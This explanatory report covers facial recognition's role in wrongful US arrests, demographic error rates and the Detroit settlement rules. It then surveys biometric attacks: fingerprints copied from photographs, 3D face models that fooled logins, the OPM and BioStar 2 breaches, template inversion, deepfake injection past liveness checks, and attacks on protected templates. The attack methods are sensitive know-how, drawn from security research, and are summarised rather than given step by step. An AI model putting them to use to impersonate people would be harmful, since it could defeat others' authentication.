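Craig estimated, without citing a test, that the software would misidentify people 96% of the time if police used it alone. This is compatible with the miss rates of about 0.1% that leading algorithms achieve in NIST's tests. Those rates cover only searches that use good portraits of people who are in the gallery.

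### Why the line-up added so little evidence

A line-up tests a witness by placing the suspect among other people, called fillers. Suppose police suspect a man because of his number plate. If he is innocent, he should look no more like the culprit than the five fillers do, and a witness who guesses will pick him one time in six. But a face search selects a man because he looks like the culprit, so he usually resembles the culprit more than the fillers do, and the witness is likely to choose him even if he is innocent. The ACLU calls this a "rigged lineup" in its *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024).

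The strength of a line-up identification as evidence is a ratio:

strength = chance of picking the suspect if guilty / chance of picking the suspect if innocent

Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 80% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect one time in six. The witness is then 4.8 times as likely to pick a suspect who is guilty as one who is innocent. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 60% of the time, that ratio is only 1.33. For a suspect who had a 10% chance of being guilty beforehand, an identification raises the chance to about 35% in the first case but only about 13% in the second. These percentages are invented, but any close lookalike weakens the evidence in the same way.

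The Detroit line-up was even weaker, because the contractor was largely repeating the software's comparison. She was comparing Williams's face with pictures from the same video that the probe image came from.

### Error by race, sex and age

Williams's lawyers argued that the software was especially likely to misidentify him because he is Black. They relied on NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences, which found the highest false positive rates for West African, East African and East Asian people and the lowest for Eastern Europeans, often with a hundredfold difference. False positives were also more common for women than for men, and for the oldest and youngest people, though race generally had a larger effect. Miss rates differed much less between groups.

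With a hundredfold difference, a threshold that gives one false match in a million comparisons for one group can give one in 10,000 for another. A likely cause is a shortage of training pictures from some groups. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which fits this explanation.

But the differences varied widely between algorithms, and some of the most accurate search algorithms showed no measurable difference in false positives. The company that supplied search software to Michigan's police recommended algorithms from ROC or NEC. According to the complaint, the two algorithms ROC submitted to NIST misidentified Black people far more often than white people, while NEC did not enter that part of the study. NIST also used no surveillance images. The study therefore cannot show how much Williams's race contributed to the match.

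In December 2025 the British government published results from the National Physical Laboratory, which had tested the software police use for face searches of the UK's national police database. At one setting, the false positive identification rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men.

Most of the known wrongful arrests in the United States have been of Black people, according to Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*. Biased software could contribute to this, but so could whom the police search for and whose pictures are in their galleries. Witnesses also tend to be worse at recognising people of another race, and the contractor who picked Williams was white.

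### How well people judge candidate lists

Police forces rely on human reviewers to catch the software's mistakes. The psychologist David White and his colleagues tested how well this works in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015). Participants had to decide whether the person they were looking for was among the candidates that software had selected from a large database of passport photographs.

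Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces and more than 60% of the children's. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better but still made many mistakes. The task was hard because the software had already removed the faces that were easy to reject.

These were passport photographs, so poor image quality does not explain the errors. A reviewer with a dark still from a shop camera has a harder task, and may also trust the software too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

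A second examiner helps less than one might expect, because a close lookalike is likely to fool both examiners. If each wrongly accepted 30% of lookalikes and their errors were independent, both would accept the same wrong face 9% of the time. Because their errors are likely to overlap, the real figure would be higher.

### The rules Detroit accepted in 2024

Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, Associated Press, 2024). The city also accepted new rules, set out in the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024). The table compares these rules with what happened to Williams.

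| Williams's case | Rule under the settlement |
|---|---|
| Police used face recognition to investigate shoplifting | Police may use it only for serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasion |
| A detective submitted a dark, partly hidden face | An examiner must record the quality of the probe and reject unsuitable pictures |
| The warrant request omitted the problems with the match | The request must include a report on the probe's flaws and the suspect's other photographs in the gallery |
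| The contractor had seen only the video | Only someone who saw the culprit in person may view a line-up |
| The contractor knew about the match, and Bussa was in the room | The officer showing the photographs must not know who the suspect is, and nobody may tell the witness about the match |
| A match and a line-up were enough for a warrant | Police need further independent evidence and approval from two commanders |

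Police must also have independent evidence against a suspect before they hold a line-up. This is probably the most important rule, because it stops them from showing a witness someone whose only link to the crime is a resemblance found by the search. Another rule forbids using the photograph that the search returned. That rule alone would not have helped Williams, because Bussa used his current licence photo instead of the expired one the search had returned, and a person who looks like the culprit in one photo can still look like him in another.

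The settlement also required an audit of arrests and warrants that followed face recognition leads between 2017 and August 2023. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

Detroit police told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that after the Williams case they had already introduced a policy requiring three independent approvals. But in February 2023 they wrongfully arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match and line-up. None of the later arrests on the ACLU's list took place in Detroit, which is encouraging, but such cases often take years to become public.

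### The known cases and the ACLU's actions in 2026

When it announced a lawsuit in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), the ACLU knew of 15 people whom US police had wrongfully arrested after false matches. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, September 2026) reported that Jacksonville police had arrested a man identified only as Nick. He does not appear to be on the ACLU's list, which would bring the total to at least 16.

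The true number is probably higher, because defendants may never learn that police used face recognition. In an Ohio case, a detective removed all mention of it from a search warrant application, according to a brief by civil liberties groups in NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026). No one knows how many searches US police have made, so the known cases cannot give an error rate.

Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, was arrested in 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026. *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest* describes letters the ACLU sent that month to three Maryland police departments, demanding apologies and new policies. Someone had fraudulently withdrawn money from several Maryland banks, and a bank investigator sent the suspect's picture to an email list of police and private investigators. A member of the list ran a face search and sent back Williams's name.

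Detectives compared the pictures by eye and thought they looked similar. They did not check whether Williams, who had never been to Maryland, could have been there. She spent six months in jail.

The Florida lawsuit, filed on 10 June, concerns Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. According to the amended complaint, an officer photographed the security video on a computer screen, and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office apparently used such pictures for its search. A sergeant there reported a "93% match" to Dillon, which was a similarity score and not the probability that Dillon was the man.

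The restaurant's manager had described the man as a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. He told the investigating officer that he had never visited the city and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Licence plate readers had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county around that date. The officer left all this out of the warrant application, but included that the manager had picked Dillon from a photo line-up and written that she was "100%" sure. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. The city does not comment on pending litigation, according to Kiowa County Press' *Law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect*.

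The ACLU is also supporting Jason Killinger, whom Reno police arrested after a casino's face recognition system matched him to someone else (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit*).

### Is a match only an investigative lead?

Police departments reply that a match is only an investigative lead and that officers must find other evidence before making an arrest. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, has said he would probably throw an officer out of his office for offering a face recognition hit as probable cause. Jacksonville Beach's written policy calls results from the FACES system "strictly investigative leads".

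This is a sound rule, and following it would probably have prevented most of the known arrests. A call to Robert Williams's employer could have cleared him, and seriously checking Dillon's location could have cleared Dillon. Face recognition can produce useful leads that officers then confirm with fingerprints or phone records. An innocent person may never learn about a lead that officers checked and dropped, so the public cases cannot show how often police follow the rule.

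But they do show that a warning is not enough. The report on Robert Williams had one in red ink, and Bussa still called the result a hit. Waters's own office sent out Dillon's "93% match" and was responsible for two other wrongful arrests, those of Nick and Jalil Richardson. Richardson, a North Carolina man, spent nearly three months in jail according to the ACLU, or more than 50 days according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026).

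A warning can also get lost when a lead passes between organisations. The bank investigator told one Maryland department that face recognition software had identified Kimberlee Williams, but told the other two only that someone had "recognized" her. Those detectives did not know the lead came from face recognition, so they could not treat it with caution for that reason.

The cases also show how officers can believe they have confirmed a lead when they have mostly repeated the original comparison. In more than half of the 15 cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo line-up. In others, an officer compared the pictures and agreed with the software. Detroit and Indiana now prohibit arrests based only on a face recognition result and a photo line-up.

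## Biometrics copied from photographs and stolen from databases

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams because software matched his face to a picture of someone else. A face or fingerprint login can also fail when the match is correct, if the sensor is reading a copy. Engineers call this a presentation attack, whether the copy is a printed photograph, a video on a screen, a mask or a cast finger.

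An attacker first needs a face or fingerprint to copy, and can get these one person at a time from public photographs or by the million from a stolen database.

### The German defence minister's thumb

On 27 December 2014 Jan Krissler, a security researcher known as Starbug, told a hackers' congress in Hamburg that he had copied the thumbprint of Ursula von der Leyen, then Germany's defence minister, from photographs. Earlier copies had usually started from an object the victim had touched, such as a glass or a phone. The Chaos Computer Club said in its announcement of the talk, *Fingerprint Biometrics hacked again* (2014), that there would no longer be any need to steal such objects.

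Krissler used commercial fingerprint software and several close-range photographs, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. One came from a press release by the minister's office, and he had taken another from three metres away.

The German broadcaster DW's headline, *Hackers have minister's fingerprint* (2014), slightly overstated the evidence. Krissler had reconstructed most of the print on a computer. *High-Resolution Photos Fool Fingerprint, Iris Readers*, a Tom's Guide report on a talk he gave three months later, describes blank areas where the photograph had been too reflective. Krissler predicted that a few more pictures of the minister's hand would fill the gaps and that a mould made from the result would then unlock her phone, but he did not show a copy of her thumb opening any device.

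At the later talk, in Vancouver in March 2015, he unlocked his laptop on stage with a mould made from a photograph of his own index finger. The photograph was taken with a zoom lens from about three metres away, in bright daylight. In 2013 he had also unlocked an iPhone 5S within 24 hours of its release, but according to Dawn, he made that dummy finger from a smudge on the phone's screen, so he needed the phone itself.

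Together, the two talks make it plausible that a finished copy of von der Leyen's thumb would have worked. But Krissler could choose the light and the pose when he photographed his own hand, and he knew which finger opened the laptop. One success on stage also doesn't show how often the method works. Harry Sverdlove, a security company's chief technology officer, told TechNewsWorld that most ordinary photographs do not have enough detail to show all the necessary ridges, and that social media sites usually compress pictures further.

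Smartphone cameras are a threat as well as professional ones. In *Security Impact of High Resolution Smartphone Cameras*, Fiebig, Krissler and Hänsch (2014) demonstrated that an attacker could use the cameras in a victim's smartphone to extract and forge fingerprints. They warned that a forger could also plant a copied print at a crime scene, which no improvement to a login system would prevent.

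Politicians and celebrities are the most exposed, because press photographers take so many sharp pictures of them. Someone who copies a fingerprint to unlock a phone still has to get hold of the phone. Krissler said that he himself used Apple's fingerprint login more than any other security method, SC Media reported.

### Virtual U and the head models built from online photographs

Faces are much easier to photograph than fingertips. By the mid-2010s, some face login products checked for movement, such as a smile or a turn of the head, to reject flat photographs. *Virtual U* (Xu, Price and colleagues, 2016) tested whether these products could tell a living face from a computer model of one.

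The researchers collected photographs of 20 volunteers from social media and other websites, and used them to build a three-dimensional model of each volunteer's head that could change expression. A phone displayed the model, and the view changed as the phone moved, much as a real head looks different from different angles. The researchers then presented the display to five commercial face login products.

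The models fooled four of the five products, with success rates from 55% to 85% (11 to 17 of the 20 volunteers). The fifth product rejected every model. But models built from new indoor pictures of the volunteers facing the camera fooled all five products every time. The fifth product had therefore rejected the first set because the faces were not accurate enough, not because it had detected a screen.

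These results are ten years old and come from products that used an ordinary colour camera. They do not apply to phones that measure the depth of a face with infrared light, because those phones can detect that a screen is flat. As the researchers concluded, any login that relies only on colour pictures and movement is still vulnerable to a sufficiently realistic model.

The experiment also shows how a privacy problem becomes a security problem. Building the models required no theft, because the volunteers' photographs were already online for friends and colleagues to see, and many had probably been there for years.

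### The theft of 5.6 million people's fingerprints

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, disclosed that intruders had stolen records of background investigations, which the government uses to decide whom it can trust with sensitive work. The theft affected 21.5 million people.

The agency initially estimated that the intruders had taken the fingerprints of about 1.1 million victims. In September OPM (2015) raised the figure to 5.6 million, about a quarter of all victims, after investigators found archived records they had not previously analysed.

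The intruders also took Social Security numbers and the findings of some interviews. *OPM announces steps to protect workers from cyber threats*, a notice from the US Air Force Reserve's 446th Airlift Wing, adds that they stole the usernames and passwords applicants had used to fill in their forms.

OPM offered the victims free protection against identity theft and fraud. These services can help when a thief uses someone's Social Security number to borrow money, but they can't do anything about a copied fingerprint. The agency said federal experts believed the ability to misuse fingerprint data was limited at the time. It acknowledged that this could change as technology evolved, and promised to tell the victims if it did.

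That was a reasonable judgement about logins in 2015. A thief with millions of prints would still have had to make a cast of the right finger and take it to the right phone or door. But fingerprints barely change over a lifetime, so someone who was 25 when the thieves took their prints may have to live with the risk for 60 years.

Stolen fingerprints can also do harm without any forgery. If a foreign government had the OPM records, it could compare them with the prints it takes from visitors at the border. A match would show that a supposed tourist had gone through a US background investigation. Tests that detect fake fingerprints would not help, because the traveller would be using their own finger.

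### The exposed BioStar 2 database

Companies use BioStar 2, a system made by the South Korean company Suprema, to control who can open the doors in their buildings. Employees can identify themselves with a fingerprint or a face. On 5 August 2019, the security researchers Noam Rotem and Ran Locar found that outsiders could reach much of the system's database over the internet.

Researchers working with vpnMentor, a website that reviews privacy software, had access to 27.8 million records from a biometric security platform. Their findings appeared in *Data Breach in Biometric Security Platform Affecting Millions of Users* (2019). The records included fingerprint data, pictures of faces, home addresses and logs of when people had entered secure areas. The database stored passwords as plain text, and some were as weak as "abcd1234". According to vpnMentor, the company behind the platform was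 largely unresponsive when the researchers tried to warn it, but it closed the gap on 13 August.

The data was exposed, but theft was not proven. Suprema said it had no indication that anyone had downloaded the data. It also said the problem affected only a limited number of customers who used one of its cloud services, according to Biometric Update's *Suprema issues statement on biometric records exposure*.

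The widely reported figure of more than a million fingerprints is an estimate. Rotem and Locar took hundreds of samples because they thought copying everything would be unethical, according to BBC News' *Biostar 2*. Steven Murdoch, a security researcher at University College London who was not involved, said that people who download 100 random files from a million have good reason to believe the rest hold the same kind of data. The reasoning is sound, but it does not give the number of people affected, because one person may register several fingers.

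An intruder who controlled the system might not have needed to copy anyone's fingerprint. vpnMentor warned that hackers could replace the fingerprints on an existing account with their own and then use them to open the door.

The table shows what the victims of the two incidents could replace.

| Information | OPM | BioStar 2 | Replaceable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Stolen | Exposed | Yes |
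| Social Security numbers | Stolen | Not reported | For some victims of identity theft |
| Home addresses | Stolen | Exposed | Only by moving |
| Fingerprints | Stolen from 5.6 million people | More than a million exposed, by the finders' estimate | No |
| Pictures of faces | Not reported | Exposed | No |

vpnMentor's advice reflects this difference. It told BioStar 2's customers to change their passwords immediately, but it could only suggest that people worried about their fingerprints contact their employer or the business that held them.

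### Suprema's claim that templates are harmless

Suprema also argued that the exposed files contained templates, from which nobody could reconstruct a complete image of a fingerprint or a face. Ingersoll (2019), in *Suprema Says Biometric Data Not at Risk, Contradicting Regulator*, reported that Belgium's data protection regulator disagreed and said the breach had compromised the fingerprints and identifying images of 2,000 staff at Adecco, an employment agency.

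BBC News reported that Rotem and Locar used Suprema's own software to turn about half a dozen of the stored records into visible fingerprint patterns. Even if these were not complete images, an attacker needs only an image similar enough for the sensor to accept.

vpnMentor recommended that Suprema store a hash of each fingerprint instead, but ordinary hashing fails for fingerprints just as it does for faces. Encryption has a different weakness. As Mai, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, point out, a system that uses standard encryption has to decrypt a template before it can compare it, so it must also protect the key and the decrypted copy.

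### How template inversion works

Template inversion aims to turn a stolen face template into a new picture of a face whose template is close to the stolen one. It can't recover the original photograph exactly, because the template leaves out most of the information about the background, lighting and clothes.

Researchers train a second neural network to turn templates back into faces. They compute the templates from public photographs of other people, and penalise the network when the face it produces gives a different template from the original photograph. Like face matching software, the trained network works on people who were not in its training photographs.

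*LBFTI* (2026) sets out the usual assumptions. The attacker has obtained a template through a database leak, an insider or an intercepted transmission, but does not know how the face matching network works internally. Mai and colleagues assumed the attacker could still run the network on other pictures, for example by buying the product.

There are two ways to test a face reconstructed from a template. The easier test compares it with the photograph that produced the template, and the harder one compares it with a different photograph of the same person. The harder test is more relevant to a thief who steals a template from a gym and tries to use the reconstructed face at a bank, because the bank will have a different picture on file.

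### What reconstructed faces could unlock

Mai and colleagues published the first systematic study of this attack on modern face templates. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, 95.2% of their reconstructions matched the original photograph and 58.1% matched another photograph of the same person. On a second set of photographs, the rates were 73.8% and 38.4%.

These experiments required a separate inversion network for each face matching network, and a thief may not know which matching network produced a stolen template. In *GMoE-FTI*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained one inversion program on templates from five matching networks and tested it on templates from other networks. They also tested four earlier programs, each trained on templates from a single network.

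The table shows the share of reconstructions that matched, again at a false match rate of one in 1,000. The pictures come from the collection Mai and colleagues used for their main result.

| Inversion program | Source of the templates | Original photograph | Another photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues | Network used in training | 95% | 58% |
| Best earlier program retested | Network used in training | Over 99% | 98% |
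| Shen and colleagues | Five networks used in training | 88–99% | 41–57% |
| Four earlier programs | Six unfamiliar networks | About 0.1% | Under 1% |
| Shen and colleagues | Six unfamiliar networks | 25–37% | 15–17% |

A stranger's face would pass about 0.1% of the time at this threshold, so the earlier programs were useless for matching the original photograph when the network was unknown. Shen and colleagues' program succeeded in about a third of such cases. Keeping the network secret still gives some protection, but much less than before. Their program was worse than the best specialised one at matching other photographs, a trade-off for working with many kinds of template.

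A false match rate of one in 1,000 is ten times as high as NIST's login standard allows, so fewer of these faces would pass a well-configured login. But stricter thresholds do not solve the problem. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) lists an earlier attack that succeeded 73% of the time at a false match rate of one in 10,000.

Kim and colleagues reconstructed faces without a stolen template, using only 100 similarity scores for each person. Amazon's Rekognition service accepted 92.8% of the reconstructions as the right person, even at the confidence threshold of 99 that Amazon recommends for law enforcement. An earlier attack with the same number of scores succeeded only 13.9% of the time at a threshold of 90. The new attack succeeded 33–89% of the time against freely available face matching networks at a false match rate of one in a million. A service can make the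 attack harder by giving users only a yes or no answer and limiting the number of attempts.

A reconstructed face could also reveal who someone is, so removing the names from a database of templates does not make it anonymous. Mai and colleagues searched a research gallery with faces they had reconstructed from templates of other photographs. The right person came first in 92.8% of searches. Their gallery was tiny compared with PimEyes's, and a web-wide search would return more lookalikes.

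So templates are a risk even though they are not pictures, at least if they are ordinary unprotected ones. An accurate template has to preserve what distinguishes one face from another, and an inversion program can use that information to draw a convincing substitute.

### Can a login work without secrecy?

Defenders of biometrics reply that a login does not have to depend on keeping a face secret. A border officer can compare a traveller with a passport photograph even if thousands of pictures of the traveller are online, because the officer can see a living person at the desk. A login could work the same way if it could reliably distinguish a person from a copy. Krissler accepted part of this argument and called liveness detection "very important", SC Media reported.

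A passive liveness check analyses an ordinary picture or short video for signs of a copy, such as the edge of a sheet of paper, the pixels of a screen or unusual skin texture. An active check requires the user to do something, such as turn their head, and analyses the response. Some devices also use infrared light to measure depth.

To test these checks, laboratories present both real people and a range of copies. They measure two errors:

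- the share of copies that the system accepts as living people
- the share of living people that it rejects as copies

As with a match threshold, a developer can improve either figure at the expense of the other.

In September 2023, NIST published its first test of passive liveness software, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, by Ngan, Grother and Hom. The test covered 82 algorithms. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*, businesses could be confident that the best of them would catch most spoofing attempts, and combining several algorithms gave better results. Realistic silicone masks were harder to detect. In that part of the test, only three algorithms wrongly rejected fewer than 5% of real users, according to Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification*.

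In an earlier round of tests by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), four systems stopped every attack, while another accepted 88% of copies on screens and paper, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The results also varied with the model of phone.

The latest DHS results, from March 2026, cover six active and 12 passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three active systems met the department's limit on accepted copies, but only one passive system did. The table shows three of the better performers.

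| System | Type | Copies accepted | Real users rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | Under 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |
| IDEMIA Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |
| Unnamed system | Active | 0% | About 6% | Met the department's goal |

Suppose 100,000 people apply for bank accounts online, and 1,000 of them are impostors using copies of someone else's face. At Paravision's error rates, 17 of the copies would pass the liveness check, and the bank would wrongly reject up to about 500 real applicants. At IDEMIA's rates, 33 copies would pass and about 4,750 real applicants would fail. Either system would stop most of the fraud, but the bank would need another way to serve the real applicants it rejected.

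Low error rates in a laboratory are also easier to achieve than lasting security, because testers have to choose their copies in advance, while an attacker can see which ones fail and try something else. Xu and colleagues fooled five products already on the market by showing them models on a kind of display that the products could not recognise.

### Deepfakes and fake camera feeds

A deepfake is a realistic picture or video that AI software has generated or altered, for example by putting one person's face on another's body. Some programs can do this live, so the false face can turn or smile when an active check requires it.

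An attacker can show a deepfake on a screen in front of the camera, but the liveness check can still look for signs of the screen. The attacker can also feed the video directly to the login software as if it came from the camera. This video contains no screen edge or paper texture, because no camera photographed a screen or a sheet of paper. Mai and colleagues drew the same distinction in 2017 between showing the sensor a fake face and injecting an image behind it.

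The DHS test was partly a response to this technology. SC Media's *DHS ramps up fight against deepfake ID fraud* lists deepfakes and synthetic media among the test's targets, along with masks and digital displays. But Biometric Update's account of the results gives each system a single error rate for all attacks, so Paravision's 1.7% is not the chance that a deepfake would pass. The figure is even less useful for judging injected video, because a presentation attack test puts the copy in front of a camera.

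The inversion experiments give some idea of what happens if a fake picture bypasses the camera. Mai and colleagues assumed they could inject their reconstructions directly into the software, and Kim and colleagues submitted theirs to Amazon's matching service. Neither experiment included a liveness check, and most of the pictures matched. Face matching alone does not defend against injection, so a service also needs evidence that the video came from a real camera during the login.

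How hard it is to fool a face check depends on who controls the camera. At a border gate, the government owns the camera and an officer can watch the traveller. To unlock a phone protected by face recognition, a thief must have that phone and fool its built-in sensor. But when someone opens a bank account from home, the bank has to rely on the applicant's camera, so an impostor can choose the device, alter its software and practise in advance.

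The defence of biometrics is therefore convincing for border gates and well-designed phones, but much less so for remote identity checks. Even a good liveness check needs updates to detect new kinds of copies, and people whose faces or fingerprints have already leaked depend on the company to make those updates.

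## Biometric templates that can be replaced

When thieves copy a website's password database, the website can make its users choose new passwords. Template protection tries to offer a similar remedy for biometrics. The service stores a transformed version of each template, and if someone steals it, the service cancels it and creates a different one from the same face or finger.

Another solution is to keep faces out of the service's database. A phone checks its owner's face and then logs in with a cryptographic key, which the owner can cancel if the phone goes missing.

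### Why an ordinary hash fails

If a website stores passwords as hashes, or one-way scrambles, a thief who steals the hashes has to guess each password. Users can still log in because they type exactly the same characters every time.

Juels and Wattenberg explained in *A Fuzzy Commitment Scheme* (1999) that fingerprint readers almost always extract different information from the same finger, even in readings taken moments apart. Two photographs of one face also produce slightly different templates. A hash function turns even nearly identical inputs into unrelated outputs, so nobody can tell from two hashes whether the original readings were similar.

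Rounding the numbers does not solve the problem. Suppose a service records only whether each of a template's 512 numbers is positive or negative, and each of the resulting bits has a 1% chance of changing between photographs, independently of the others. All 512 bits would match in only about 0.6% of logins (0.99⁵¹² ≈ 0.006), so a service that required an exact match would reject the right person more than 99% of the time.

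Juels and Wattenberg noted that most biometric systems stored templates in readable form. They also pointed out that someone who logs in with a fingerprint can replace it at most nine times, once for each remaining finger.

### Cancelable biometrics

One solution is to distort the biometric on purpose. The service applies the same distortion when a person registers and each time they log in, and compares only the distorted versions. If these leak, it switches to a different distortion. Kaur and Khanna's *Non-invertible Biometric Encryption to Generate Cancelable Biometric Templates* (2017) credits this idea to Ratha, Connell and Bolle's *Enhancing security and privacy in biometrics-based authentication systems* (2001).

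PolyProtect, a recent method for face templates, gives each person a secret set of coefficients and exponents. It takes the numbers in the template a few at a time and combines each group into a single number. For a group of five, the formula is:

p = c₁ × v₁^e₁ + c₂ × v₂^e₂ + … + c₅ × v₅^e₅

Here v₁ to v₅ are numbers from the template, c₁ to c₅ are the coefficients and e₁ to e₅ are the exponents. A shorter example uses the two-number template (0.6, 0.8), the coefficients 3 and −2, and the exponents 2 and 1. The protected value is 3 × 0.6² − 2 × 0.8 = −0.52. If this value leaks, the service can choose the coefficients −4 and 5 and the exponents 1 and 2, and the same face then gives −4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8² = 0.8.

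A thief who has both the value −0.52 and the secret numbers still can't be sure what the template was, because (0, 0.26) and infinitely many other templates also give −0.52. PolyProtect reduces 512 numbers to 103 when it uses groups of five that don't overlap, and to 508 when neighbouring groups share four numbers. More overlap makes people easier to recognise but also makes the template easier to reconstruct.

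### A fuzzy commitment with three bits

Juels and Wattenberg instead used an error-correcting code. Engineers normally use such codes to send messages over noisy connections. The simplest one repeats each bit three times, so 1 becomes 111 and 0 becomes 000. If noise changes one bit and 110 arrives, the receiver takes a majority vote and reads it as 1.

In a fuzzy commitment, the noise comes from the biometric. Suppose a reading of someone's face has only three bits, and the first reading is 101. The system picks a random key, say 1, and encodes it as 111. It compares 111 with 101 and writes a 1 wherever they differ, which gives 010. It stores this difference and a hash of 111, and discards the key and the reading.

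Later the same person gives the slightly different reading 100. The system flips the bits marked in the stored difference, which turns 100 into 110. The majority vote gives 1, so the system hashes 111. This hash matches the stored one, and the system accepts the person. If a stranger's reading is 010, the same step gives 000, which decodes to 0. The hash of 000 does not match, so the system rejects the stranger.

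This code is far too short for real use. Four of the eight possible readings decode to 1, so a stranger with a random reading would have a 50% chance of getting in. A thief who stole the stored data could try both keys, see which hash matched and use the difference to recover the first reading exactly.

Juels and Wattenberg suggested a 511-bit code that hides a 76-bit key and corrects up to 85 wrong bits, or about 17% of the reading. A thief would face about 76 billion trillion possible keys. A 76-bit key was adequate in 1999, but NIST now requires keys used in phishing-resistant logins to have a strength of at least 112 bits. For a given length of reading, a longer key generally means that fewer errors can be corrected.

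*Fuzzy Extractors* (Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2008, the full account of work first published in 2004) presents a more general method. A fuzzy extractor derives a nearly random key from the biometric itself and produces the same key again from any sufficiently close reading. The mathematics also covers biometrics whose bits are not evenly random, whereas Juels and Wattenberg's security proof assumed they were.

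Neither method can make a face harder to guess. If one stranger in 1,000 can pass a face check, a thief with the stored data can try photographs of other people and expect to succeed after about 1,000 faces. This is roughly as hard as guessing a 10-bit key, however long the real key is. At a false match rate of one in a million, it is about as hard as guessing a 20-bit key or a six-digit PIN. The thief can make these guesses on their own computer, where a website's limit on wrong guesses doesn't apply.

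### The three requirements of ISO/IEC 24745

ISO/IEC 24745, the international standard on protecting biometric information, sets three requirements for protected templates. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, define them as follows:

- **Irreversibility:** nobody can feasibly reconstruct the original template from the protected one.
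- **Unlinkability:** nobody can tell that protected templates in two different systems came from the same person.
- **Renewability:** the operator can issue a new protected template from the same biometric if the old one leaks.

A renewable template is of little use if it is reversible. A thief who has reconstructed the original template still has it after the protected version is cancelled.

### Attacks on fuzzy commitments

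In *Fuzzy Commitments Offer Insufficient Protection to Biometric Templates Produced by Deep Learning*, Keller, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2020) reconstructed people's pictures by exploiting the fact that faces can be guessed. They tried other people's faces until one opened the commitment, which revealed the exact bits of the victim's first reading, just as the correct key would in the three-bit example. A neural network then estimated the original template from those bits, and another program turned the template into a picture.

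In the simplest test, more than 78% of the reconstructions unlocked the victim's account at a false match rate of one in 1,000. Amazon's Rekognition service matched 64.8% of the reconstructed faces to the original photograph and 44.6% to a different photograph of the same person. Even in the hardest test, against a system with different software, the reconstructions succeeded 50 to 120 times as often as a stranger's face would.

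The attack therefore broke irreversibility. It also broke unlinkability, because a thief could reconstruct a face from one company's database and look for the same person in another's.

### Attacks on PolyProtect and the loss of accuracy

An impostor needs only a template close enough to the original to match it. The inventors of PolyProtect had argued that recovering the exact template was mathematically impossible, because many templates give the same protected values. In *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect*, Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026) assumed that a thief had the protected template and all its secret numbers. They used standard mathematical software to search for a template that gave nearly the same protected values. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, between 68.5% and 100% of the results were close enough to the original template to impersonate its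 owner.

The researchers then changed how the system chooses the secret numbers. It tries a random set, attacks the result itself and keeps the set only if the attack fails. This reduced the thief's success rate to 4.4% or less, but the system also rejected more genuine users. The table gives results for one of the two face matching networks they tested, with groups of five that share three numbers.

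| Pictures | Genuine users rejected, no protection | Rejected, random secrets | Rejected, selected secrets | Templates inverted, random secrets | Inverted, selected secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled photographs | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 98.3% | 0.5% |
| Phone videos | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 99.6% | 0.9% |
| Infrared videos in a car | 1.4% | 1.1% | 5.8% | 99.2% | 0.4% |

Under good conditions, this drawback is small compared with the gain in protection. But in the car, the system went from rejecting about one genuine user in 70 to about one in 17. Choosing the secrets also took about half an hour of computing per person on the controlled photographs. Choosing them this way protects only against attacks like the one the system tries on itself. PolyProtect's inventors originally tested it with a weaker attack than this one, so a still stronger one may follow.

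Stragapede, Merrick and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems*, tested PolyProtect on photographs of 942 people from an aid project in Ethiopia. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, the system rejected 4.0% of genuine users without protection and 1.0–2.8% with it. The improvement came from giving each person different secret numbers, not from better face recognition. When the researchers let impostors use the victim's secret numbers, the system rejected 4.0–7.2% of genuine users at the same false match rate.

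In the same study, protection reduced the linkability of face templates from 0.76 to about 0.08, on a scale from 0 (unlinkable) to 1 (fully linkable). The researchers also failed to invert any templates when neighbouring groups shared few numbers, but they used the older, weaker attack.

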